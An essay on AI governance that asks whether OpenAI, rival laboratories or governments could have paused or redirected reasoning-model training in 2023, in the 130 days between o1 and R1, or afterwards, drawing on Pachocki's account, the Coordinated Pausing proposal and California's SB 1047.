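Before OpenAI released o1, very few people would have had to agree to change course. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's RLSlow project gave it confidence in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. OpenAI's chief scientist and a colleague spent the night of that result at the office, wondering how to alert people to what it meant. The company then had more than a year before it released o1. It had no sales of reasoning models to lose, and its rivals had not seen the result.

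For that window to matter, OpenAI would have had to treat RLSlow as a reason to approach governments and rivals before making a product. *Coordinated Pausing*, published in September 2023, offered a plan for such cooperation. If a model failed a safety test, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work, until adequate safeguards were in place. But an early reasoning model would probably have passed the tests, so the plan would have needed a different trigger, such as a new training method. Other laboratories might also have found the method independently. DeepSeek released its preview so soon after o1 that it may already have been working on something similar, in which case OpenAI's silence might have delayed the method's spread by only months.

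Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling agents. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to pausing to develop non-agentic systems or verification methods, which could be studied without a dangerous agent.

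The period between o1 and R1 lasted 130 days. Everyone now knew the method worked, but OpenAI had kept the details private. It also hid o1's chain of thought. According to Pachocki, it did so mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring and secondarily to prevent distillation. Containing the method would have required the leading American companies to agree on limits almost at once, and DeepSeek to keep R1 and its paper private. Governments were far from ready. Newsom vetoed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, 17 days after o1's release, and the bill would have required safety precautions without banning the new training. This was probably the least promising of the three periods, because companies now had an incentive to copy o1 and no agreement could have been ready in time.

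After R1, nobody could withdraw the method. Governments could still have limited the largest training runs, barred agents from some kinds of work or made developers pay for any damage. In early 2025 this would have required lawmakers to act against a danger that few of them had seen. By late 2026 they had seen it, and many people inside the companies were asking for rules, but the companies also had revenue to protect, with Anthropic alone at a run rate of $81 billion. An effective limit would have needed either an agreement with China or an American government willing to give up part of its lead for safety.

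Stopping the method was probably easiest in 2023, though OpenAI had little reason to stop and the delay might have been short. Redirecting it was still possible in 2026, but much harder. The missed opportunity most likely to succeed may have come in 2025, when governments could have taken the modest step of requiring outside checks on agent training before companies had built so much of their business on it.
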